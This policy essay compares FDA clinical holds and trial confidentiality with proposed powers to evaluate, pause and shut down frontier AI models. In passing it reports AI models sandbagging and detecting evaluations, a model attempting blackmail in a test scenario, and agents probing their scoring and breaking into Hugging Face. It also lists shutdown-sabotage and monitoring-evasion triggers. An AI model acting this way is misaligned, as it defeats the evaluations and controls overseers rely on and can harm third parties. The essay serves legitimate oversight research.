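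A developer that never sees the test questions can still learn too much from the scores. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a developer submits ten versions of a model, each of which behaves dangerously in 10 per cent of the situations the test covers. The scores will vary by chance, and the best of the ten will on average show dangerous behaviour in only 5 or 6 per cent of cases. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the danger will appear to have fallen by almost half, although the model is no safer. Checking a trial's results repeatedly and declaring success at the best moment creates the same problem. An evaluator can reduce it by limiting how often a developer may submit a model and by running a fresh test on the version the developer chooses.

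The comparison with trials is imperfect because a drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a developer is supposed to change a model that fails. To do that, the developer needs to know roughly what went wrong. An evaluator might report that the model concealed its actions from its supervisors, and how often, while keeping the exact scenarios and scoring rules private. Some faults will take longer to fix because the engineers have less information. An evaluator that found an immediate danger should probably share the full details and write a new test, much as a monitoring committee gives up some secrecy to warn patients.

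### What models may detect

An AI model may behave differently when something in its instructions or surroundings indicates a test. A drug's chemistry doesn't change when it is studied, so in this respect the model is more like the patients in a trial, whose expectations can affect how they feel. This is one reason researchers don't tell patients which treatment they are getting.

Apollo Research found signs of this in March 2025 in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* reports that, in one version of a test for deliberate underperformance, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 33 per cent of runs. In one run, the model gave several wrong answers to a biology test because its instructions suggested that a high score would prevent its release. It then reasoned that this was probably an ethics test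 and that it should answer correctly. Apollo's researchers said that a model's recognition of a test "reduces the trust we can have in our evaluations".

Models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned evaluations in at most 1 per cent of runs. That difference is hard to interpret because a model might detect a test without mentioning it, and evaluators would then have no warning that the result was unreliable.

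Keeping a test secret may not be enough to prevent this. In 2025, researchers at Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, built their own version of a scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had attempted to blackmail a fictional employee. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* reports that they built it before Anthropic published its method, yet Opus 4 identified the scenario as a test in its reasoning, and did so again after they changed the names. It stopped mentioning a test only after they added ordinary office emails and made the incriminating ones subtler. The model seems to have been responding to how artificial the scenario was, so evaluators need tests that are realistic as well as secret.

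Keeping test scenarios secret still matters for later models. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a scenario that an evaluator publishes this year may be in the training data for next year's model.

Scoring rules need similar protection. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents tried to learn how they were being scored, according to METR's investigation.

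### What the public should know

Withholding interim results from patients is defensible because they agreed to join the trial, a committee monitors the data on their behalf, and the results are normally made public when the trial ends. Most people exposed to the risks of frontier AI have not agreed to them. No organization reviews every frontier model on their behalf with the regular access that a monitoring committee has, and AI development has no end date when the results would be made public.

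Most of what the public could learn about a safety test would not distort its results either. A patient who hears an early result can leave the trial and change its outcome, but a voter who reads that a model failed a safety test does not change the model. There are reasons to withhold details that could reach a future model through its training data, teach developers to pass a test, or help criminals, but they don't justify hiding that a model failed.

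Cotra argues more broadly for publishing the evidence behind safety conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves. Companies would learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is difficult to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate over standards. Other researchers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

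Her second and third points are especially strong because AI has no settled safety standards. A monitoring committee can give a one-sentence recommendation partly because doctors broadly agree on how to compare death rates. If an AI evaluator announced only that a model's risk was acceptable, a reader could not tell whether the judgement was sound.

Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods in an appendix but withheld its code and the instructions it had given its own AI systems. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could. But the evidence itself was limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had six days in total at OpenAI's offices, and had so much material that they left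 much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But The Indian Express, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it had told its past evaluators that they controlled their conclusions and what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

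The terms that followed vary between evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it may publish | What it must withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without Anthropic's approval | Details covered by narrowly defined redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A report that Anthropic has approved | Anything Anthropic does not approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations | Redacted confidential information, and some of what staff tell it |

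METR may publicly question a redaction as long as METR does not reveal the redacted information, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026). Anthropic plans to give evaluators at its middle level of access the same right and to let them publish without approval. SecureBio has no such protection yet, so Anthropic could in principle block an unwelcome report from it.

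According to terms that thezvi quotes from Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, the company may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish something based on a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

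Limits on an evaluator's access also limit what it can publish. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, and said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

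A worried employee might say nothing if a manager had to approve the conversation. Such conversations are less necessary in drug trials because the committee relies mainly on the hospitals' records rather than on what the sponsor's staff are willing to say.

Neither company is breaking an established rule. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In the meantime, each company can negotiate its own terms with each evaluator.

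### Whether secrecy protects the companies

Critics could say that this uses the respectability of medical confidentiality for a different purpose. A trial's secrecy keeps results from the sponsor, which would benefit from knowing them, whereas a frontier AI developer usually knows the results and the public does not. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what it covers.

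METR's autumn review of Anthropic gives some support to this objection. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said that it was removing material that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is partly commercial, since a company would like to keep its rivals behind, but it could also be about safety, since faster rivals might leave everyone less time for precautions. It has little to do with keeping a test valid. Anthropic, the company under review, chose what to redact, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave to each motive.

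An overseer can publish a halt decision and its reasons while keeping the contents of the tests private. If it stopped a training run, it could announce which activity it had stopped, what kind of dangerous behaviour it had found and how often, how confident it was, and whether all its members had agreed. None of this would show a developer which questions to train on or a criminal how to repeat the behaviour.

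METR's experience shows that this separation is at least possible. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also publish its review disagreeing with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, even though Anthropic had little reason to welcome it. Readers of these reports know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns.

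But others cannot fully check a published reason when the evidence behind it is redacted. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. This would matter more after a halt, when the developer would have billions of dollars at stake and could claim that the secret evidence supported its side. The overseer could not answer in detail without exposing its tests. A second body, such as a court or a regulator with its own experts, would need to see the full evidence and say publicly whether it supported the decision.

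The reply therefore works well for test questions and scoring rules, where secrecy protects the measurement, but less well for trade secrets, which the developer has an interest in defining broadly. An overseer could require the developer to give a specific reason for each redaction, and someone other than the developer could settle disputes. CTTI recommends making a monitoring committee's minutes and reports available to the sponsor and regulators, as needed, after a trial ends. An AI overseer could similarly set a date for reviewing each redaction, and release old tests when it no longer relied on them or on close variants.

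## The legal power to order a halt

An AI overseer could publish sound reasons for a halt and still lack the power to make a developer obey. FDA can order the sponsor of an American drug trial to stop without a court's permission or the sponsor's agreement. Few AI regulators have a similar power, although some laws come close, and politicians and companies proposed stronger laws in 2026.

### What a clinical hold rests on

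The statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New drugs* prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. An experimental drug has no approval, so a sponsor needs an exemption to ship it to hospitals for a trial. Section 505(i) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides one for research, and a sponsor gets it by filing an IND. A clinical hold in effect suspends the exemption.

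AI companies may train, use and release models unless a particular rule forbids it, which is the opposite of FDA's starting point. To adopt FDA's approach, a government would first have to make it illegal to do some frontier work without submitting a filing.

Section 505(i)(3) authorizes the clinical hold. The health secretary, acting through FDA, may at any time prohibit a sponsor from conducting a trial if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants. In judging the risk, FDA must consider the investigators' qualifications, what is known about the drug, the trial's design, the disease and the patients' health. A risk that would be unreasonable in a trial of a headache pill might be acceptable in a trial for cancer patients with no other treatment. The statute also allows holds for other reasons listed in FDA's regulations.

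FDA can halt a trial without proving that the drug is dangerous. According to FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, part of a handbook on drug review, the agency's drug centre uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study can avoid unreasonable risk. If the sponsor of the heart tablet left out its animal studies, FDA could stop the trial because it would have no way to judge the risk. The 30-day wait after filing gives FDA time to read the evidence.

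### Grounds for early and later trials

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) lists the grounds for a hold. FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial if it exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure that informs them about the drug is misleading or seriously incomplete, or if the IND contains too little information to assess the risks. With some exceptions, FDA may also hold a trial for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes if the sponsor excludes men or women who could have children just because the drug might harm their fertility or their future children.

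All of these grounds also apply to Phase 2 and Phase 3, but FDA can hold a later trial for one more reason, which is that its plan is clearly too poor to meet its stated objectives. Patients accept the risks of a large trial partly so that doctors can learn from it, and a trial that cannot meet its objectives exposes them to those risks for nothing. FDA gives sponsors more freedom in designing Phase 1 studies, as it explained in 1987 when responding to objections to the proposed grounds.

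FDA can also hold one study to protect another. Suppose that while hospitals were enrolling patients for the heart-tablet trial, a second study offered the tablet to everyone who joined. Patients would have little reason to choose the first trial, where they would have an even chance of getting a dummy pill. FDA may hold the second study if there is reasonable evidence that it is interfering with the first. The hold would ordinarily stop only new enrolment, so patients already taking the tablet could continue.

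An AI regulator with grounds this broad could stop a release because the developer's safety tests were too weak to detect a danger, without having to show that the danger existed.

### From a doubt to an order

When FDA finds a problem that might justify a hold, it must first try to settle the matter with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. If the heart tablet's sponsor proposed too few blood tests, a phone call and a revised plan might be enough. FDA could order a hold without this discussion if it learned of the 95 and 45 deaths.

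The decision to order a clinical hold is usually made by the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, several levels below the head of the agency. The director can give the order by telephone. The order must identify the studies it covers and briefly explain the reasons for the hold. The FDA must then send a full written explanation as soon as possible, and within 30 days. A sponsor may therefore have to stop work up to a month before it receives that explanation.

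The sponsor can ask FDA to reconsider, but the trial stays stopped in the meantime. A sponsor that continued the trial anyway would break federal law, and would later have to ask the same agency to approve its drug.

Ending an IND altogether is slower because FDA generally has to propose the termination and let the sponsor respond before it acts. A mistaken hold delays the sponsor and costs it money, which can be serious for a small company, but FDA can reverse it. Officials can reasonably act faster and on weaker evidence when their decision is temporary.

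A hold can also be partial. FDA might allow the heart-tablet trial to go ahead at a low dose but not a high one, or let the current trial run while blocking later ones under the same IND. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) describes both uses.

### How often FDA orders holds

FDA's drug centre receives about 1,500 first-time INDs a year. Agency researchers examined all those submitted in the 2013 fiscal year and found that FDA had put about 9 per cent on hold. They started collecting data on rare diseases in 2010, when patients' groups and others worried that drug development was too slow, according to FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*. The rate of holds was similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers.

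The most common reasons for a hold concerned manufacturing, such as whether the sponsor could reliably make a pure and stable drug. Problems with the plan for treating patients came next, then problems with the animal studies. So a typical hold at this stage comes before anyone has been hurt and often concerns something the sponsor can fix.

The 2013 study leaves out holds on trials already under way. Pink Sheet's count covers all hold letters:

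| Fiscal year | Full holds | Partial holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 275 | 123 | 398 |
| 2017 | 360 | 180 | 540 |

Partial holds rose by 46 per cent over the three years and full holds by 31 per cent. FDA did not necessarily become stricter, because the number of trials may also have grown. Holds are routine at FDA, and its reviewers order hundreds a year, mostly without public attention. They therefore have many chances to learn when a hold does more good than harm.

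### The University of Pennsylvania holds

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that prevents the body from clearing ammonia. In September 1999 he joined a Phase 1 trial at the University of Pennsylvania, in which researchers used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. They were looking for a safe dose to give later to babies with a fatal form of the disease, and did not expect the treatment to help Gelsinger. He received the virus on 13 September and died four days later after a severe immune reaction.

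FDA put the trial on hold and sent inspectors. They concluded that, under the trial's own rules, the researchers should have stopped and consulted the agency after earlier patients had serious liver reactions. They also reported that Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the trial's limit when he received the virus, and that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. In January 2000 FDA extended the hold to all the gene therapy trials at the university's institute.

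The university disputed some of these findings. In 2005 it paid $517,496 to settle the federal government's allegations about the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

If the inspectors were right, FDA could have stopped the trial before Gelsinger joined it. The agency already had the legal power, but it did not get the information in time. The trial also had a stopping rule, but the researchers had to apply it to their own work. An AI regulator with the power to order a halt could also fail to get the information in time if a developer ran its own safety tests and decided which results to report.

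The wider hold in January is harder to judge, because Gelsinger's death was not direct evidence that the institute's other treatments were dangerous. Stopping those trials was reasonable if the same people had supervised them under the same procedures, since FDA could no longer rely on their reports. But patients in a well-run trial might have lost a treatment because of failures in another. FDA's draft guidance *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002) described how the agency could limit a hold to one hospital or extend it to a whole study after an investigator seriously broke the rules or submitted false information.

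By the same reasoning, if an AI regulator caught a developer hiding one model's failed safety test, the regulator would have grounds to stop work on the developer's other models until someone had checked those models' safety test results.

### Sarepta and a drug already on sale

In July 2025 FDA had to deal with safety problems in one company's trials and its approved product at the same time. Sarepta Therapeutics sold Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it, and Sarepta had stopped supplying it to patients who couldn't walk. Then the public learned that a 51-year-old man had died of liver failure in a Sarepta trial of a different gene therapy, which used the same type of virus to carry the gene.

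On 18 July FDA put Sarepta's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease the man had, on hold. It also asked Sarepta to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, because it wanted to keep supplying boys who could still walk. Three days later it agreed, saying that it needed to preserve its working relationship with FDA, and it paused shipments at the end of 22 July. On 28 July FDA recommended resuming shipments to boys who could walk.

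FDA could not use a clinical hold against Elevidys because a hold applies only to research, but it had other ways to compel Sarepta. Elevidys is a biological product, and FDA can suspend such a product's licence if it has grounds to revoke the licence and sees a danger to health. It can also order a recall of batches that pose an imminent or substantial hazard. These steps are more drastic than a hold and require stronger findings. For ordinary drugs, too, the government usually has to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before it withdraws approval, under the section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938).

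Approved products have a good claim to stronger protection, because FDA has already reviewed the evidence for them and patients who depend on them may have no alternative. But many more people use an approved product than take part in a trial, so a new danger can do more harm while the company and the agency argue. Sarepta took four days to stop shipping after FDA's request, and might have taken longer if it had not needed the agency's goodwill.

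The case matters for AI because developers often discover what a model can do only after millions of people have started using it. If a halt law covered training and testing but ended at release, the regulator could only request a halt when those discoveries were made.

### What AI laws already allow

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI laws, technical standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, Asia and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping it possible: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law.

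The share depends on what counts as a separate law. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws about chatbots, none of which is among the seven. Without them, the share would be seven out of 27. But of the seven, only the EU law, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running. The others provide for measures such as suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use a system.

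Even the EU's power to stop a running system belongs to private parties. The company using a high-risk system, or the person it assigns to oversee the system, is supposed to interrupt it when something goes wrong. Perez found that no public authority could use that power. An investigator who takes a patient off a drug has a similar role, which does not replace FDA's.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision Perez identifies for the general-purpose models that frontier companies build. It allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This request has more force than FDA's appeal to Sarepta, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold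 a "structured dialogue" with the developer, much as FDA tries to settle a problem before imposing a hold.

Article 93 covers a model's availability on the market, but it does not give the Commission a clear way to stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model. FDA is in almost the reverse position. It can halt research with a phone call, but it has to use slower or more drastic powers once a drug is on sale. A complete power to halt frontier AI would have to apply both before and after a model goes on the market.

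In the United States, no federal law gave an agency a general power to halt AI work when Perez wrote in October 2026, and state AI laws mainly required companies to report, assess or disclose risks. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, issued that June, did not change this. Perez points out that the order's section on frontier models says it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets up classified tests of models and a category of trusted partners. An article from the Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, criticises the lack of established criteria for who qualifies as a partner.

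American officials have still managed to delay and restrict models. A week after the order, the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. That month OpenAI also postponed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, after the government requested it through voluntary agreements. These methods can work quickly, but a company can't check such a demand against a list of grounds like FDA's, and the public can't tell a safety decision from a political one.

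### Whether law or technology is missing

Perez also studied what happened in 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI. He had two language models from different companies classify each one and settled some of their disagreements himself. In 972 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those, somebody could have stopped it but did not. The other 632 lacked something that would have made a stop possible:

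| Type of system | Missing legal authority | Missing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Not autonomous | 467 | 71 |
| Assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acting with limited supervision | 5 | 30 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

Overall, the main gap was legal, but for systems that acted with limited supervision, as frontier AI agents increasingly do, it was mostly technical. The second finding is fragile because it rests on only 35 incidents, and Perez warns that the autonomy ratings were the least reliable. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles and only six involved software agents.

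The larger finding also depends on how Perez classified incidents. Perez counted harmful AI-generated images and similar content as a legal gap, although no technology can reliably screen for it in advance. Someone who gave that limitation more weight would classify many of the incidents as technical instead. Incident databases also tend to miss dangers that someone quietly stopped in time.

An FDA clinical hold works because doctors and nurses can stop giving patients the drug. An order to stop an AI agent may fail if copies of it are running on other companies' computers, or if nobody has built a way to cut off its access. A law on halting AI would therefore need to give someone the right to stop AI systems and require companies to keep those systems stoppable. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but the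 governor vetoed it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would create both the duty and the power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

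The US AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to block new requests to a model, cut off users, reduce the model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. If a dangerous incident occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might have one ability disabled before considering a full shutdown. A partial clinical hold works in a similar way.

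The secretary could act if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal that its developer never intended. Other triggers include unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and a system's unauthorised access to its own weights. The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reports that the bill calls the danger a "loss-of-control scenario".

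The secretary could act on any of these triggers only after something had gone wrong, whereas FDA can hold a trial because the sponsor has not shown that it is safe. Requiring an incident first may be the right test in an emergency, since shutting down a widely used model could itself do harm. It is less suitable before anyone has used a model, when a halt would be least disruptive.

The bill also leaves gaps. It would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, from companies that offer them to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. A company that kept its most capable model for internal use might fall outside it. Anadolu notes that the emergency powers generally concern behaviour outside controlled tests, so even the Hugging Face incident might not have triggered them.

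A company that received an order would have to obey as soon as practicable and preserve the model's records and weights, which would make the shutdown reversible. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider through a 48-hour procedure, and could later challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would stay in force in the meantime, as a clinical hold does.

Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company at the bill's revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not defy the order for long. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might be able to afford the fine. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the American fine at the maximum rate. A drug's sponsor cannot make a similar calculation about a clinical hold, because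 it cannot sell the drug without FDA's approval.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were more likely to misuse it, and that companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient instead of competing on safety. The July attack on Hugging Face supports his doubt about speed. It was over before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, so an order to OpenAI would have come too late. The bill could still help with an incident that lasted weeks, or stop a developer from restarting a dangerous system.

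Companies could do only the minimum under almost any safety rule. Drug sponsors face the same temptation, and FDA deals with it partly by judging each trial on its own evidence instead of by a checklist.

### Power to block a model before release

An emergency shutdown comes late, so other proposals would let a regulator intervene earlier. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI, and Anthropic published a proposed law with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would require outside tests for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It would also let a government agency block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

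Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Because of the spending test, it would cover a wealthy laboratory that had not sold anything, which the Kill Switch bill would leave out.

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out the main difference, which is that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a model's release. That evaluator would have about as much formal power as a data monitoring committee, while Anthropic's agency would be closer to FDA.

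The think tank Third Way also wants mandatory review before release. Its paper *Check Before Launch* recommends that decisions to block a model be reversible and last for a limited time. A clinical hold has no expiry date, so the sponsor has to persuade FDA to lift it. If a block on an AI model expired automatically, the regulator would have to make its case again or let the developer proceed. That would protect companies from a neglectful agency, but it would also reward a developer that withheld evidence until time ran out.

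### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.

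The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further models. The company could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

Amodei's proposed wait resembles the 30 days after an IND filing. In both cases, work is on hold by default for a fixed period and may then go ahead unless an agency intervenes. But FDA's wait comes before the first patient takes the drug, while Amodei's would begin after the company had trained the model. His wait would not by itself prevent the training run or delay the model's release, which would depend on other parts of the law.

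The two periods also have different purposes. The 30 days is meant to give FDA's reviewers time to read a filing. Amodei wants to slow development as well as leave time for tests, so the right length depends on how fast AI is improving and how long the tests take. A wait with no tests would delay a dangerous model without showing that it was dangerous.

The exception for safety work could be hard to enforce. An engineer might use the new model to write software that monitors other models, and colleagues might then use the same software to train a successor. The agency would need access to the company's internal records to know whether the company was actually waiting.

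Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei said it could get longer. Even the shortest wait he proposes for everyone is more than four times as long. The gap is understandable, because a company that waits alone may lose ground to its rivals. That risk also gives Amodei a commercial interest in a law that makes them wait too.

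His final principle would let regulators block training or release when a model passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. Congress similarly gave FDA a broad standard of unreasonable risk and let it write more detailed grounds. But FDA could draw on decades of experience with trials, whereas it is unclear what an AI agency would use to decide whether safety had improved enough.

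thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan's mandatory reports and tests but doubts that they would have "teeth". He suspects that a developer could write a report that met the legal requirements without revealing much. Some of the agency's tests would avoid this problem, because the developer would not control the results. But the agency would still have to be willing to use its power to block a model when the results were ambiguous and the developer objected.

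Other critics, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A permanent ban would need a definition of superintelligence that officials could apply to a model before it was finished. A hold avoids some of this problem because the regulator only has to decide whether a particular project may go ahead on current evidence.

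### Who would give the order

The main powers and proposals differ as follows:

| | Clinical hold | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually an FDA division director | European Commission | Secretary of homeland security | Government regulators |
| Grounds | Unreasonable risk, missing information or other listed defects | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Loss of control or serious harm | Unacceptable risk, or capability that outpaces safety |
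| What can stop | A proposed or running trial | A model's availability on the market | Some or all of a model's operation | Training, internal use or release |
| Built-in wait | 30 days after filing | None | None | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successors |

The rank of the person who decides may matter as much as the grounds for a halt. An FDA division director is a specialist who handles holds as part of the job. A cabinet secretary has many other duties, can be fired by the president, and would probably face calls from the company's executives, its customers and members of Congress before shutting down a popular model. Political seniority does have some advantages, since stopping a model used by hospitals and banks could affect the whole economy, and voters can hold elected leaders responsible for that choice. But if only a cabinet secretary can order a halt, a small, early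 one may never seem important enough to bring to the secretary.

A law could divide the power according to what is at stake. Specialist officials could briefly delay a training run or an internal test, as FDA's division directors do with trials, while only more senior officials could shut down a widely used model. The specialists would then use their power often enough to become good at it. They would need protection from political pressure, since an official who feared dismissal might hesitate to stop a powerful company's work.

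## Conditions for resuming after a halt

The FDA division director who orders a clinical hold usually also decides when it ends. The director can start a hold with a phone call, but the hold ends only after the sponsor shows in writing that it has addressed the agency's concerns.

### How a clinical hold ends

In its full explanation of a hold, FDA lists the deficiencies and usually describes what the sponsor must supply to resolve each one. It lists lesser comments separately, and the sponsor can deal with those later. The sponsor then asks in writing for the hold to end and submits a complete response, which must address every deficiency.

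Suppose FDA stopped the heart-tablet trial and listed two deficiencies: the sponsor had not analysed deaths by dose, and the hospitals were testing patients' blood too rarely. If the sponsor sent only the analysis, its response would be incomplete and FDA would have no deadline for replying. If it addressed both deficiencies, FDA would have 30 days to lift or keep the hold and explain why. FDA might still conclude from the analysis that the tablet was dangerous at every dose and keep the hold, in which case the sponsor could try again.

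If FDA misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. A new IND, by contrast, takes effect after 30 days if FDA does nothing. The difference is reasonable because a hold means that somebody has already found a serious problem.

If FDA ordered a hold by phone on 1 March and took its full 30 days to explain it, the sponsor would have the letter on 31 March. If the sponsor then spent ten weeks preparing its response, it would reply on 9 June, and FDA could take until 9 July to answer, more than four months after ordering the hold. FDA can also lift a hold in part.

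### Appeals, inactive status and termination

A sponsor that thinks FDA is wrong can ask it to reconsider. The sponsor first takes the dispute to the reviewers and their managers, may suggest that FDA consult outside experts, and can appeal to more senior officials. Everyone except the outside experts works for the agency that ordered the hold. Most sponsors therefore have good reason to supply what FDA wants, even if they disagree, unless the request is impossible or would ruin the trial.

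If every study under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, FDA may declare the IND inactive, after giving the sponsor 30 days to object. The sponsor can revive it by submitting a new plan, but must then wait up to 30 days, as it did with the original IND. After five years of inactivity, FDA may terminate the IND.

When FDA proposes to terminate an IND, the sponsor normally has 30 days to reply and can have a hearing if FDA rejects the reply. If patients face an immediate and substantial danger, FDA can terminate the IND immediately, and can reinstate it later if the sponsor provides new evidence.

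### Conditions written before and after a halt

Drug trials set some conditions for restarting before a halt and others after it. The plan for a trial can specify what would stop it and what would restart it, so everyone knows in advance. For example, the plan for an early trial might require that if two of the first six patients have a serious liver reaction, nobody else receives the drug until the monitoring committee has reviewed both cases and agreed on a lower dose.

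FDA mostly writes the conditions for lifting a clinical hold after it imposes the hold. The law sets only the general standard of unreasonable risk in advance. FDA cannot list a trial's deficiencies until it finds them, since the problem might be a contaminated batch, a missing animal study or a cluster of deaths.

Conditions written after a halt fit the problem that occurred, but they leave more room for pressure. An official can ask for more than is necessary because they dislike a project, or for less because a company has been lobbying them. Writing the conditions in advance reduces both risks, because the people writing them do not yet know whom they will help, but the conditions may not cover the danger that later appears.

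FDA's procedure partly makes up for this. The sponsor has a written list to work from, and FDA must give its reasons each time it keeps the hold. FDA can still raise a new concern if the sponsor's response reveals one, and a rule against doing so would be hard to justify when patients are at risk.

### How long holds last

FDA generally keeps hold letters confidential, so most of what outsiders know about the length of holds comes from companies' announcements. These examples show how widely it varies:

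| Treatment | Reason for the hold | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Novavax's combined Covid-19 and flu vaccine, 2024 | Suspected nerve disorder in one participant | 26 days |
| bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle-cell disease, 2021 | One leukaemia and one suspected blood disorder | Nearly 4 months |
| Solid Biosciences' gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, 2019–20 | Serious reaction in one patient | About 11 months |
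| Tanezumab, an experimental painkiller, 2012–15 (partial hold) | Nerve changes in animals | About 2 years and 3 months |

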